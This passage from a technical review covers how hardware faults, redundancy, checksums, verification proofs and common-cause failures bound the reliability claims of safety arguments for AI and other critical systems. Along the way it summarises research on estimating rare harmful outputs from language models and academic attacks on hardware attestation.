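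Two years later, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reported weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Recombination avoids zeros, but it tends to overestimate, and it treats the two parts of each state as independent when they may not be. The paper's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one state in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, the probability of passing nine thresholds is 10^-9. This method was more accurate than the earlier ones on models with one and four layers, and about as accurate on a model with two. Recombination could do better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates.

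In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often larger models answer a fixed query harmfully. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering. If the steered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write an answer, they count it as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. Ordinary tests miss much of this risk. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

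Hardware faults hardly matter at these probabilities. When the estimate is 10^-9, a hardware term of 10^-13 is far smaller than the disagreements between estimation methods. Researchers also have trouble confirming estimates for events much rarer than 10^-9. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for models that outsiders can access only through an online interface, limits its accuracy claims to the range where direct sampling could check them.

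Hardware faults would matter more if researchers could calculate much smaller probabilities from a model's weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. Using about as much computation as N random samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. So far it works only for networks with random weights. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, even matching random sampling on one 432-parameter model would be a major breakthrough.

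Such a calculation is about the function that the weights define, so it gives only P(harm given H). If engineers instead run the deployed system a billion times and count the harmful outputs, the count includes any that faults caused. But nobody can run a system often enough to confirm a risk of 10^-15, so only estimates that leave out hardware faults could reach such small numbers.

### Theorems that allow one fault

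The decomposition keeps the original theorem and adds a term for hardware. Some researchers have instead proved a theorem about a more permissive hardware model, H′, which allows certain faults. The theorem "if H′ holds, then S" covers more of what a physical machine might do, and the hardware term needs only the probability of a fault outside H′. "This device never acts without a valid proof" then becomes "this device acts without a valid proof with probability at most p". If p is calculated only from the faults that H′ permits, other faults can make the true probability higher.

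Fault-tolerant typed assembly language, which David Walker and colleagues at Princeton University introduced in 2007, is designed to tolerate one fault per run. A program in this language does every calculation twice, in separate registers. Before each write to memory, the machine compares the two copies of the value and of the address, and stops if either pair differs. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if one copy ever depends on the other. This check is necessary because an ordinary compiler may delete a repeated calculation as redundant. For a program that passes, a theorem guarantees that under at most one fault the machine either writes what a fault-free machine would have written or stops before writing anything wrong. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the program will finish.

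Meola and Walker, in *Faulty Logic*, make the fault model a replaceable part of the proof. The programmer marks the points where a variable might change, and the logic tracks the faults so far. Suppose a program sets x and y to 3, and either may then change. If the model allows one fault, the programmer can prove that x or y is still 3. If it allows two, the programmer can't prove this, and the program needs a third copy.

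They also use the logic to verify a check for single bit flips that uses fewer resources, which stores 3n in place of n. A flipped bit changes a number by a power of 2, which is never a multiple of 3, so the program can detect the change by dividing by 3. For n = 5, the program stores 15, or 01111 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 4 gives 11, which fails the check. But flipping the last two bits gives 12, which passes, and the program reads it as 4. The proof is still valid, but it covers only single flips, and multiple flips were more common in the GPU simulation described earlier.

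The most realistic example in "Faulty Logic" is a program that signs messages with RSA, a common encryption method. A single fault during signing can reveal the secret key. Meola and Walker prove that if at most one value changes, in any way, the program either produces the correct signature or marks its output as bad.

They justify the limit of one fault by noting that two in one run are rare enough to ignore. If faults are independent and average 10^-9 per run, the chance of two or more is about (10^-9)²/2, or 5 × 10^-19. That would put the hardware term far below the 10^-15 in the earlier example. But the figure depends heavily on independence, because a defective core like Facebook's core 59 could make the same mistake in both copies.

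### Multiplying the reliability of each step

Rely, a programming language from MIT, allows any number of faults and assigns a probability to each. Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard designed it for chips that save energy by tolerating occasional errors, and they describe it in *Verifying Quantitative Reliability of Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (2013). The work attracted some early interest in AI safety, and MIRI published an interview about it, *Michael Carbin on integrity properties in approximate computing* (2014).

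The programmer tells Rely how often each kind of operation works. In the main example, every addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparison and read from unreliable memory fails with probability 10^-7. The program is part of a video encoder. It compares a block of 16 by 16 pixels with 20 blocks from an earlier frame and picks the most similar, by adding up squared differences in a running total s. For each pixel it does the following:

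- t1 = the pixel in the earlier block (one read);
- t2 = the pixel in the current block (one read);
- t = t1 − t2 (two reads and a subtraction);
- s = s + t × t (three reads, a multiplication and an addition).

Ten steps can fail here, so all of them work with probability (1 − 10^-7)^10, or about 0.999999. A block has 256 pixels, which makes 2,560 steps, and comparing s with the best total so far brings the count to 2,564. For 20 blocks, the program takes 51,280 steps that could fail, and

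*(1 − 10^-7)^51,280 ≈ 0.994885.*

The programmer asked for a correct answer with probability at least 0.99, so Rely accepts the program.

The result is a lower bound because Rely counts every fault as a wrong answer, even though a slightly wrong total would often leave the same block in first place. In the terms above, Rely calculates a bound on P(H fails) for one run and sets P(harm given H fails) to 1, so the programmer doesn't need to know what a failed addition produces.

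Multiplying the probabilities assumes that steps fail independently, but dropping this assumption barely changes the bound. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, however the failures are related. Here the sum is 0.005128, so the bound falls only from 0.994885 to 0.994872. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) analyses the same program without assuming independence and proves a bound of 0.992832, which still meets the requirement.

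Reliability is harder to bound for loops without a fixed limit. If such a loop keeps updating a value with unreliable operations, Rely gives the value a reliability of 0, because the product of the operations' reliabilities could keep shrinking. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (2020) outlines a way to get a better bound for a random walk of unknown length, run on hardware that fails with probability 10^-7 in each iteration. The bound can be high if the loop usually ends soon. For example, a loop that averages 1,000 iterations finishes without a fault with probability at least 1 − 1,000 × 10^-7, or 0.9999.

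A failure rate of 10^-7 per operation would be far too high for a language model, because a query that takes 2 × 10^14 operations would have about 20 million errors. Real chips fail much less often. A GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and has one corruption per million chip-hours fails about once in 1.4 × 10^24 operations. The probability of a fault during the same query is then at most about 1.4 × 10^-10, roughly in line with the earlier estimate.

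Rely still depends on some parts of the machine never failing. The processor must fetch and decode every instruction correctly and compute the right addresses, and the checks that keep a program within its own arrays must work. A fault in these parts could make the program jump to arbitrary code or overwrite unrelated data. Carbin and colleagues could reasonably leave such faults to more reliable hardware, since a wrong choice of block only makes a video file slightly larger. A safety argument would need a separate term for these faults.

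### A second system that may be perfect

Engineers often guard against failure by adding a second system, called a channel, that can make things safe by itself. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the target was for it to fail in no more than one emergency in a thousand. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler.

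Multiplying the two failure probabilities would be wrong if some emergencies are harder than others. Suppose 1% of emergencies are hard, and each system fails in 10% of the hard ones and in none of the rest. Each system then fails in one emergency in a thousand. Both fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of emergencies, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million that multiplying would give.

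Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that does hold. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is not perfect. Then:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if A fails and B is imperfect.
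2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect before the emergency begins. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A fails this time.
4. So the reactor fails to shut down with probability at most p_A × p_B.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs could spoil both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a shared cause defeats both, which gives a bound of about

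*C + p_A × p_B.*

With C = 10^-5, p_A = 10^-3 and p_B = 10^-2, the bound is 2 × 10^-5. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 10^-4 would shrink their product to 10^-8 but lower the bound only to about 10^-5.

As an example of a shared cause, they describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and both had known faults. The aircraft used the one it rated healthier, which issued correct commands but couldn't transmit them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed.

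Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their calculation because they consider them better understood and rarer than design faults, but they say that adding them would be easy. Let h be the probability that a hardware fault disables B in a given emergency. Adding h to the bound is enough, even if such a fault always coincides with a failure of A. An h of 10^-9 makes no practical difference to a bound of 2 × 10^-5. But an idle backup could break long before anyone needs it, so h may be much larger unless someone tests the backup regularly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, later extended the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels, which may suit hardware better because any physical device might fail.

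The same reasoning could apply to an AI model with a small, formally verified filter on its outputs. If the model responds dangerously to one request in 10,000, and the filter has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10^-6 plus C and h. This bound holds for requests drawn at random from normal use. If someone has found a request that always makes the model respond dangerously, p_A is 1, so the bound is no better than the 1% chance that the filter is imperfect.

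## How far can redundancy and checking reduce undetected faults?

All the bounds in the last section improve if fewer faults go unnoticed. Engineers can do a calculation several times and compare the answers, or do it once and check the answer with a test that takes less computation. Either way they add hardware, which can also fail.

### Three copies and a vote

Suppose three chips do the same calculation. Each gets it wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. The result is wrong if exactly two chips err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The total is

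*3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.*

If p is 10^-4, this comes to about 3 in 100 million, over 3,000 times better than a single chip. The formula is exact for yes-or-no answers, because two wrong chips always agree. It overestimates the risk for longer answers, because two chips with unrelated errors will usually give different wrong answers, and the voter can report that it found no majority.

If the voter itself gives the wrong output with probability v, the total becomes

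*v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³).*

If the voter is as unreliable as the chips, with v = 10^-4, the whole arrangement is slightly less reliable than one chip. With v = 10^-9, the total is 3.1 × 10^-8, and the voter adds little to it. Comparing three answers usually takes far less work than producing them, so building a reliable voter is realistic.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1952) asked what happens if every part is unreliable, including the voters. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, he assumed that each gate errs with a fixed probability ε, however large the machine is.

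Take a gate that outputs the majority of three inputs. If the inputs should all agree and each is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

*ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).*

When a signal passes through layer after layer of three-input majority gates, each with error probability ε, its error level settles at about ε + 3ε² if ε is below 1/6. Gates that err 1% of the time, for example, hold the signal's error level at about 1.03% indefinitely. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error level drifts to one half, and the output is no better than a coin toss. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller) later proved that the 1/6 limit applies to all formulas (circuits in which each gate feeds only one other) built from three-input gates, not just to von Neumann's design.

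In a useful circuit the inputs to a gate don't always agree, so von Neumann needed a more general construction. His first one requires ε below 0.0073 and triples the number of parts for every extra layer. A calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many parts as the original, a factor he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

His second construction replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. This version uses only NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires, because wires that come from the same gate tend to be wrong together. It then sends them in pairs through two layers of NAND gates, which pushes the bundle back towards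 all 1s or all 0s. If 7% of the wires are wrong and the gates err 0.5% of the time, the restoring stage leaves about 2.4% wrong.

This construction tolerates gate error rates below 1.07%. At an error rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires still malfunctions in about 3% of operations, but a bundle of 20,000 wires malfunctions with probability below 10^-18. In von Neumann's example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called the technique impractical for the technology of his day.

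Modern chips don't need redundancy at every gate. At the rates companies have measured, a GPU gets roughly one operation in 10^24 wrong, so engineers can repeat a whole calculation instead. A more lasting problem is von Neumann's assumption that each part fails at a constant rate, whatever its inputs and history. He called this "an unrealistic assumption" and added that the rate is likely to differ from part to part. Facebook's core 59 failed every time on certain inputs while its neighbours worked, so its failure rate depended on its inputs and differed from that of other cores.

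### When every part can fail

Von Neumann's method multiplies the size of a circuit by a factor proportional to the logarithm of that size, so going from a million gates to a trillion doubles the redundancy per gate. Pippenger's *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) proved that a constant factor is enough for "almost all" functions of yes-or-no inputs. This result has limited practical use because almost all such functions need far too many gates for anyone to build. For some simple functions, the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, by Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, proved this for parity, which tests whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. An earlier proof of this result contained errors.

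All this work treats the wires as perfect. As Gács points out in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986), von Neumann's bundles need connections too intricate to fit into three-dimensional space with short wires, and longer wires are less reliable. Gács studied grids of identical cells, which need no long wires because each cell reads only its nearest neighbours. Each cell sometimes takes the wrong value.

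Andrei Toom discovered a rule that can preserve one bit in a flat grid, where every cell stores the same value. At each step, a cell takes the majority of three values: its own, its northern neighbour's and its eastern neighbour's. Suppose every cell should hold 0, but faults have produced a triangular patch of 1s with its right angle at the south-west corner. Each cell on the long side has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it changes back to 0. The patch loses its long side at every step, so one with ten cells along each short side disappears after ten steps. The more obvious rule, a majority over a cell and all four neighbours, doesn't shrink a square patch, because each corner cell and two of its neighbours are wrong, which makes three of the five values. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023), simulations suggest that Toom's rule works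 with error rates up to about 6%.

Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to build a three-dimensional machine that can carry out any computation. It stores each symbol as a plane of identical copies, repairs the planes with the rule, and computes across them. The number of copies per symbol grows only as the square of the logarithm of the computation's size.

A single row of cells is much harder to protect, since a long patch of errors has only two ends and local voting can't reliably shrink it. Gács solved this with a hierarchy in which blocks of cells simulate a more reliable row of larger cells, blocks of those simulate a still more reliable row, and so on. This hierarchy exists only as values in the cells, so faults can damage it and the machine has to repair it too. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, a later work on such machines, notes that the parts need not become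 more reliable as the machine grows. But any finite machine of this kind eventually loses its information. At best, the time it can hold one bit grows exponentially with the number of cells.

Ordinary computers have a few active processors and a large passive memory. In *A reliable Turing machine*, Çapuni and Gács (2021) proved a similar result for the simplest version of this arrangement, but only by assuming that faults occur in the processor and never in the memory. If a constant share of the memory decayed at every step, a single processor could not repair it fast enough. They also assume that faults are random and temporary, and they build the program into the machine's fixed rules, where a fault can't change it.

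The theorems show that computation can be reliable even when no part is perfect, but their fault model matches real chips poorly. Gács acknowledged in 1986 that permanent failures may matter more in practice than the temporary ones he studied, and Lei and colleagues found that every faulty GPU in their training clusters had a permanent defect. One of these GPUs passed all its tests after a reboot but was corrupting data again a month later.

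### Checks that cost less than a second run

Real computers can treat memory as nearly reliable because it repairs itself. The simplest error-correcting code of this type stores four bits of data in seven. Number the seven bits from 1 to 7 and let bits 1, 2 and 4 be check bits. The memory sets them so that there is an even number of 1s in each of three groups:

- bits 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- bits 2, 3, 6 and 7;
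- bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If bit 5 flips, the groups with check bits 1 and 4 become odd while the other group stays even. Adding 1 and 4 gives 5, the position of the bit to flip back. Server memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flip and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, and the memory then changes a bit that was right. Many servers therefore read through their memory regularly and fix single flips before more accumulate.

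These codes don't cover arithmetic. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and a different check exists for that. Suppose

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4);
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8);
- the product C = AB should have rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. We can also get these sums by adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two numbers: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turns the 50 in C into 54, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93 and the check fails.

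But suppose the faulty row comes out as (47, 46). It still adds up to 93, so the checksum misses the error. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fix in 1977, which is to choose at random which columns to include. Let r be a list of random 0s and 1s, one for each column, and compare Cr with A(Br). In the example there are four possible choices:

| r | Second entry of Cr | Second entry of A(Br) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
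| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | missed |
| (1, 0) | 47 | 43 | caught |
| (0, 1) | 46 | 50 | caught |
| (1, 1) | 93 | 93 | missed |

So the test misses this error half the time, and it misses no wrong product more often than that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the argument. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Once all the other entries of r are chosen, setting the kth entry to 0 or to 1 gives two different values for the jth entry of Dr, so at most one of them can be 0. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2 per round and at most 2^-t after t rounds with fresh random choices, which is below one in a million after 20 rounds.

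For a pair of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, a round of the check takes about 0.07% of the multiplications needed for the product itself. *Maverick* (2026) states a stronger guarantee for exact arithmetic modulo a prime. If the entries of r are drawn at random from all the remainders, one round misses an error with probability at most 1 divided by the prime, so one round is enough with a prime near two billion.

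Freivalds' guarantee doesn't depend on how the error arose, because the randomness comes from the check. Majority voting, by contrast, needs the chips to fail independently. The bound holds even for a deliberately chosen fault, as long as whoever chose it couldn't predict the random vector r. The guarantee assumes that the machine doing the check has the right A and B. If a weight was already wrong in memory, the test will accept a correct product of the wrong numbers.

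*Maverick* points out that the saving disappears when a matrix multiplies a single vector, because the check then takes as much work as the calculation. This happens when a language model writes one token at a time for one user. A server that uses the same weights for every query can avoid this by multiplying r by the weights once and storing the result. Each later check then takes very little computation, but it will always miss any error pattern that this r doesn't detect.

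### Rounding gets in the way

Rounding makes the two sides of a floating-point checksum differ slightly even on a chip with no faults, so the check needs a tolerance. The standard formula multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the relative size of a rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the result is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most training uses, so the formula gives no usable tolerance for bfloat16.

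Ma and colleagues trained models on machines with real defects and tried checksums only in 32-bit arithmetic. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines because the errors were small compared with the matrices.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the tolerance instead of deriving it. Khosla used about 80 million checksum differences from a healthy GPU to estimate a bfloat16 threshold that should give one false alarm per million matrix products, then flipped bits in finished products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent, or 76%, short of the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting data. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the last few digits. A later audit found that the analysis code had failed to count infinite differences, the most blatant errors, as alarms, which had hidden up to 14 percentage points of detections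 in some tests.

Lei and colleagues made the check more sensitive by computing the checksum inside the chip, before the result was rounded. They could do this because GPUs usually add up a bfloat16 product in 32 bits and round only at the end. In their tests, a checksum computed after rounding was as reliable only for errors roughly 10,000 times larger. In their clusters, the more precise version found all of the faults that checksums located.

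### Overheads in training and inference

Running every operation twice need not double the GPU time, because training already repeats a lot of work. To save memory, training systems often discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this recomputation, along with moments when the GPU would otherwise be idle, to execute every operation twice. On up to 32 H200 GPUs, its overhead was 3–14% compared with unprotected training.

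Running a computation twice on the same chip and comparing the results does not catch an error that repeats, as core 59's did. Lei and colleagues found defective GPUs whose errors were less consistent. When they repeated training 50 times with identical settings on one of these GPUs, only one run differed.

Their own system also compares the results of computations that training already repeats, and adds checksums for a sample of matrix products. When a checksum looks suspicious, the system reruns that part of the calculation in idle time and compares the results bit by bit. The extra time was 0.86% in production, on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. It averaged 2.35% when the checksums covered every kind of matrix product without sampling, for models of 70 and 268 billion parameters on up to 1,024 GPUs. Comparing repeated computations found 12 of the 18 incidents. No single check caught all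 eight faulty machines that the team examined more closely.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recomputes only the part of the model where errors are hardest to see: the "queries" and "keys" that determine which earlier words a language model draws on. Faults injected there barely changed the loss at first but did more damage by the end of training than faults anywhere else. Faults in most other places caused an obvious jump in the loss that later training mostly repaired, so outside the queries and keys the system only checks for sudden changes in size. Together, the recomputation and checks took 1.65–6.76% more time on models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

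For inference, Huang and colleagues propose using checksums on only some layers, because a model often recovers from errors in the others. They report that this prevents most of the accuracy loss with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer, though they estimated the overhead by counting operations instead of timing a server.

These checks reduce undetected faults by very different amounts. Suppose a fault corrupts a query with probability 10^-9. A check that catches 76% of faults lowers the probability of an undetected fault to 2.4 × 10^-10, which would hardly change a safety argument. Lei and colleagues' system found 13 of the 14 GPUs now known to have been faulty, and if it caught the same share of individual errors, the probability would be about 7 × 10^-11. A complete second run on another chip would square the original probability, lowering it to 10^-18 or less, provided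 the two chips fail independently. Most checks that need little computation only divide the risk by a constant. Freivalds' test is the only one that can be made as strong as required, but it needs exact arithmetic.

### Checks by an outside party

A customer or regulator may want evidence that a company ran the model it describes, without having to trust the company's machines. Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest guarantee. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. It expresses the model's calculation as equations and produces a proof that the output satisfies them. The customer or regulator can check the proof with much less work than running the model, and without seeing the weights. If a bit flips while the company computes the answer, the company has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of that answer. The trusted computing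 base therefore includes only the hardware that checks the proof.

Producing such a proof takes far more work than producing the answer. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by committing to the whole calculation first and then proving only randomly chosen pieces, for models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters. Sampling is good at exposing a company that cheats in every answer but much worse at catching a single hardware fault. If a fault corrupts one of a calculation's 80 pieces, an audit of 8 random pieces has only a 10% chance of catching it.

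A proof also covers only the equations. If they describe an integer version of the model while customers get a floating-point one, the proof is about a slightly different function. Auditing matrix products with Freivalds' test would take less computation, but *Seal, Then Sample* notes that an auditor who has only the commitment can't multiply secret weights by a random vector.

An auditor who does have the weights can rerun a sample of answers on a trusted machine and compare the results statistically, as the fingerprint method in the section on stored weights does. Rechecking one answer in a hundred adds roughly 1% more computation. If rounding makes two healthy machines disagree on one token in a hundred, and the wrong weights would make them disagree on ten, a few hundred tokens are enough to tell the two cases apart. But a single token changed by a fault looks just like a rounding difference.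 The comparison can therefore support the claim that a company usually runs the right model, but not the claim that any particular answer is free of faults.

Attestation requires the least extra computation because nobody repeats the calculation. The processor signs a digest of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that its maker installed. Even if the key stays secret, a processor with a defect like core 59's could sign an accurate digest of its software and then calculate wrongly.

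In 2025, several academic teams attacked the signing of attestations. Using equipment that cost no more than about $1,000, they placed small devices between a server's processor and its memory chips and observed or altered the encrypted traffic. Some recovered signing keys, which let them produce valid attestations for software the machine wasn't running. These attacks require physical access to the server, so attestation can still protect against someone who breaks in over the network. But it is weak evidence for an outsider who wants to check the company that owns the machines, because the company has that access.

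### Every checker runs on hardware too

Each of these methods ends with a machine that says "accept" or "reject", and a fault there can turn one into the other. Adding a second checker to watch the first only moves the problem. It does not follow that checking is pointless, because an undetected error usually needs two things to go wrong. Let p be the probability that the main calculation is wrong, m the probability that a working checker misses the error, and q the probability that a fault in the checker hides it. If these are independent, an error gets through with probability at most

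*p × (m + q).*

With p = 10^-9, twenty rounds of Freivalds' test and q = 10^-12, this is about 10^-15. Nearly all of it comes from m, which more rounds of the test would reduce. A checker for the checker would reduce only q, so there would be no reason to build one.

This works because the checker can only block an answer, not supply one. If it fails when the main calculation is right, it can at worst raise a false alarm. A voter produces the final output, so it can spoil a correct answer by itself, which is why v isn't multiplied by p in the earlier formula. The drawback of a checker is that blocking an answer leaves the system without one, and an aircraft or a power station can't always wait for another attempt. The checker must also treat a missing result as a rejection, which one of the verification tools in Fonseca and colleagues' study failed to do.

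A small checker is less likely to suffer a fault because it runs for less time. One round of Freivalds' test on large matrices takes about 1/1,400 as many multiplications as computing the product, so at the same fault rate it should have about 1/1,400 as many faults. If the checker is also simple, engineers can realistically prove its design correct, as Lööw and colleagues did for their processor, and run it on an older or slower chip with a long record of use.

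A checker that works differently can also catch errors that repetition would miss. A defect that depends on particular inputs tends to produce the same error when the same chip repeats the same calculation. Freivalds' test multiplies different numbers, so the defect is unlikely to cause another error, and even less likely to cause one that makes the two sides match. Using another manufacturer's chip also guards against design errors, which is why mathematicians recheck long computer proofs on different machines.

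Checking of this kind still leaves some hardware that has to be trusted. Von Neumann noticed that if a machine delivers its result through a single gate, the machine's reliability "cannot be better than the reliability of this last neuron". Engineers can sometimes avoid having a last gate. For example, three controllers can each operate their own switch in a power line that carries current only while all three switches are closed. Any one controller can then cut the power, so a fault in a single controller can't keep it on.

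## When does a fault probability fail to protect the argument?

If three chips each get a calculation wrong with probability 10^-4, a majority vote among them should be wrong about three times in 100 million. That figure holds only if the chips fail independently, the 10^-4 is accurate and covers every kind of fault, and nobody can choose where the faults strike. Any of these conditions can fail on real hardware, and the measurements may not show it.

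### Faults that strike every copy

Suppose 99% of faults hit one chip at random, but 1% hit all three at once, perhaps through a power supply that they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The vote can't correct it, so the probability of a wrong result is roughly

*0.01 × 10^-4 + 3 × (10^-4)² = 10^-6 + 3 × 10^-8.*

The shared term is about thirty times the voting term. Two more chips would shrink the voting term to about 10^-11, but the total would stay at 10^-6. To make the shared term as small as the original voting term, engineers would have to cut the proportion of shared faults from 1% to 0.03%.

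Voting over three runs does not help if one chip does all three and has a defect like the one in Facebook's core 59, which repeats the same error on the same data.

Using three chips of different designs should avoid this, as long as the designers make different mistakes. The best-known test of that idea used programs instead of chips. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

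Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. If the programs failed independently at these rates, we would expect two or more to fail together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Some of the mistakes were ones many people might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always on a machine that rounds.

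Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had cautioned in the original paper that the result came from one application and didn't show that running several versions is useless. The paper's failure counts support that caution. Three programs picked at random from the 27 would have lacked a correct majority in about 37 cases in a million on average, whereas a single program would have failed in about 700. Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer. But if the programs had failed independently, the three would have lacked a correct majority in only about one case in a million.

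### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers could measure how often components fail together instead of assuming that they fail independently, but the measurements can mislead them. In an example from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), three versions of a program each fail with probability 10^-5 per hour. Independence implies a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour, but the true rate is 10^-7. A test lasting a hundred years would most likely show no joint failures, so the engineers might accept the lower figure, which is more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical failures in electrically isolated processors, but "not provable or testable".

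Even the failure rate of a single system can be too low to measure. Civil aviation requires some systems to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement isn't extravagant, since it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But a system that just met it would fail on average once in 10^9 hours, or 114,000 years. A test would have to run three times that long without a failure to give 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

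Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, then

*P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).*

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer can give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a one in a million chance of lasting another 10^9 hours. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the system could start with more confidence, but then nearly all the confidence in a failure rate as low as 10^-9 per hour would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

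In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment recognises wrong answers. They also denied having set a universal limit on what engineers can show, because that depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in others. Requirements have nevertheless become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in 10^9 emergencies, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind claims that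 accidents will be very rare are "so often wrong".

This problem mostly doesn't affect measured rates of random hardware faults, because companies run so many copies of the same chip. A fleet of a million chips accumulates 3 × 10^9 chip-hours in about four months, so its operator could confirm a rate below 10^-9 per chip-hour for any fault it can detect. The corruption rates that companies have reported, about one corruption every one to four million chip-hours, are hundreds of times higher and so easier to measure.

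But a large fleet doesn't help much in estimating the probability of joint failures. In the last section's example, running every query on a second, independent chip lowered the probability of an undetected error to 10^-18 or less. Suppose shared causes make it 10^-15 instead. A service that answers a billion queries a day would see about one joint error in 2,700 years, so its operators would have no way to notice that their estimate was a thousand times too low.

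A good record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in conditions that haven't yet occurred. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a target of at most three minutes' downtime a year until the large outage of 15 January 1990.

### Faults that nobody has counted

Fleet statistics usually leave out design errors, which comparing chips of the same model can't reveal. A design error also has no failure rate in the usual sense, because it appears whenever an input triggers it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that conventional calculations of hardware reliability ignore design faults, so moving a complex function from software into hardware doesn't remove the problem.

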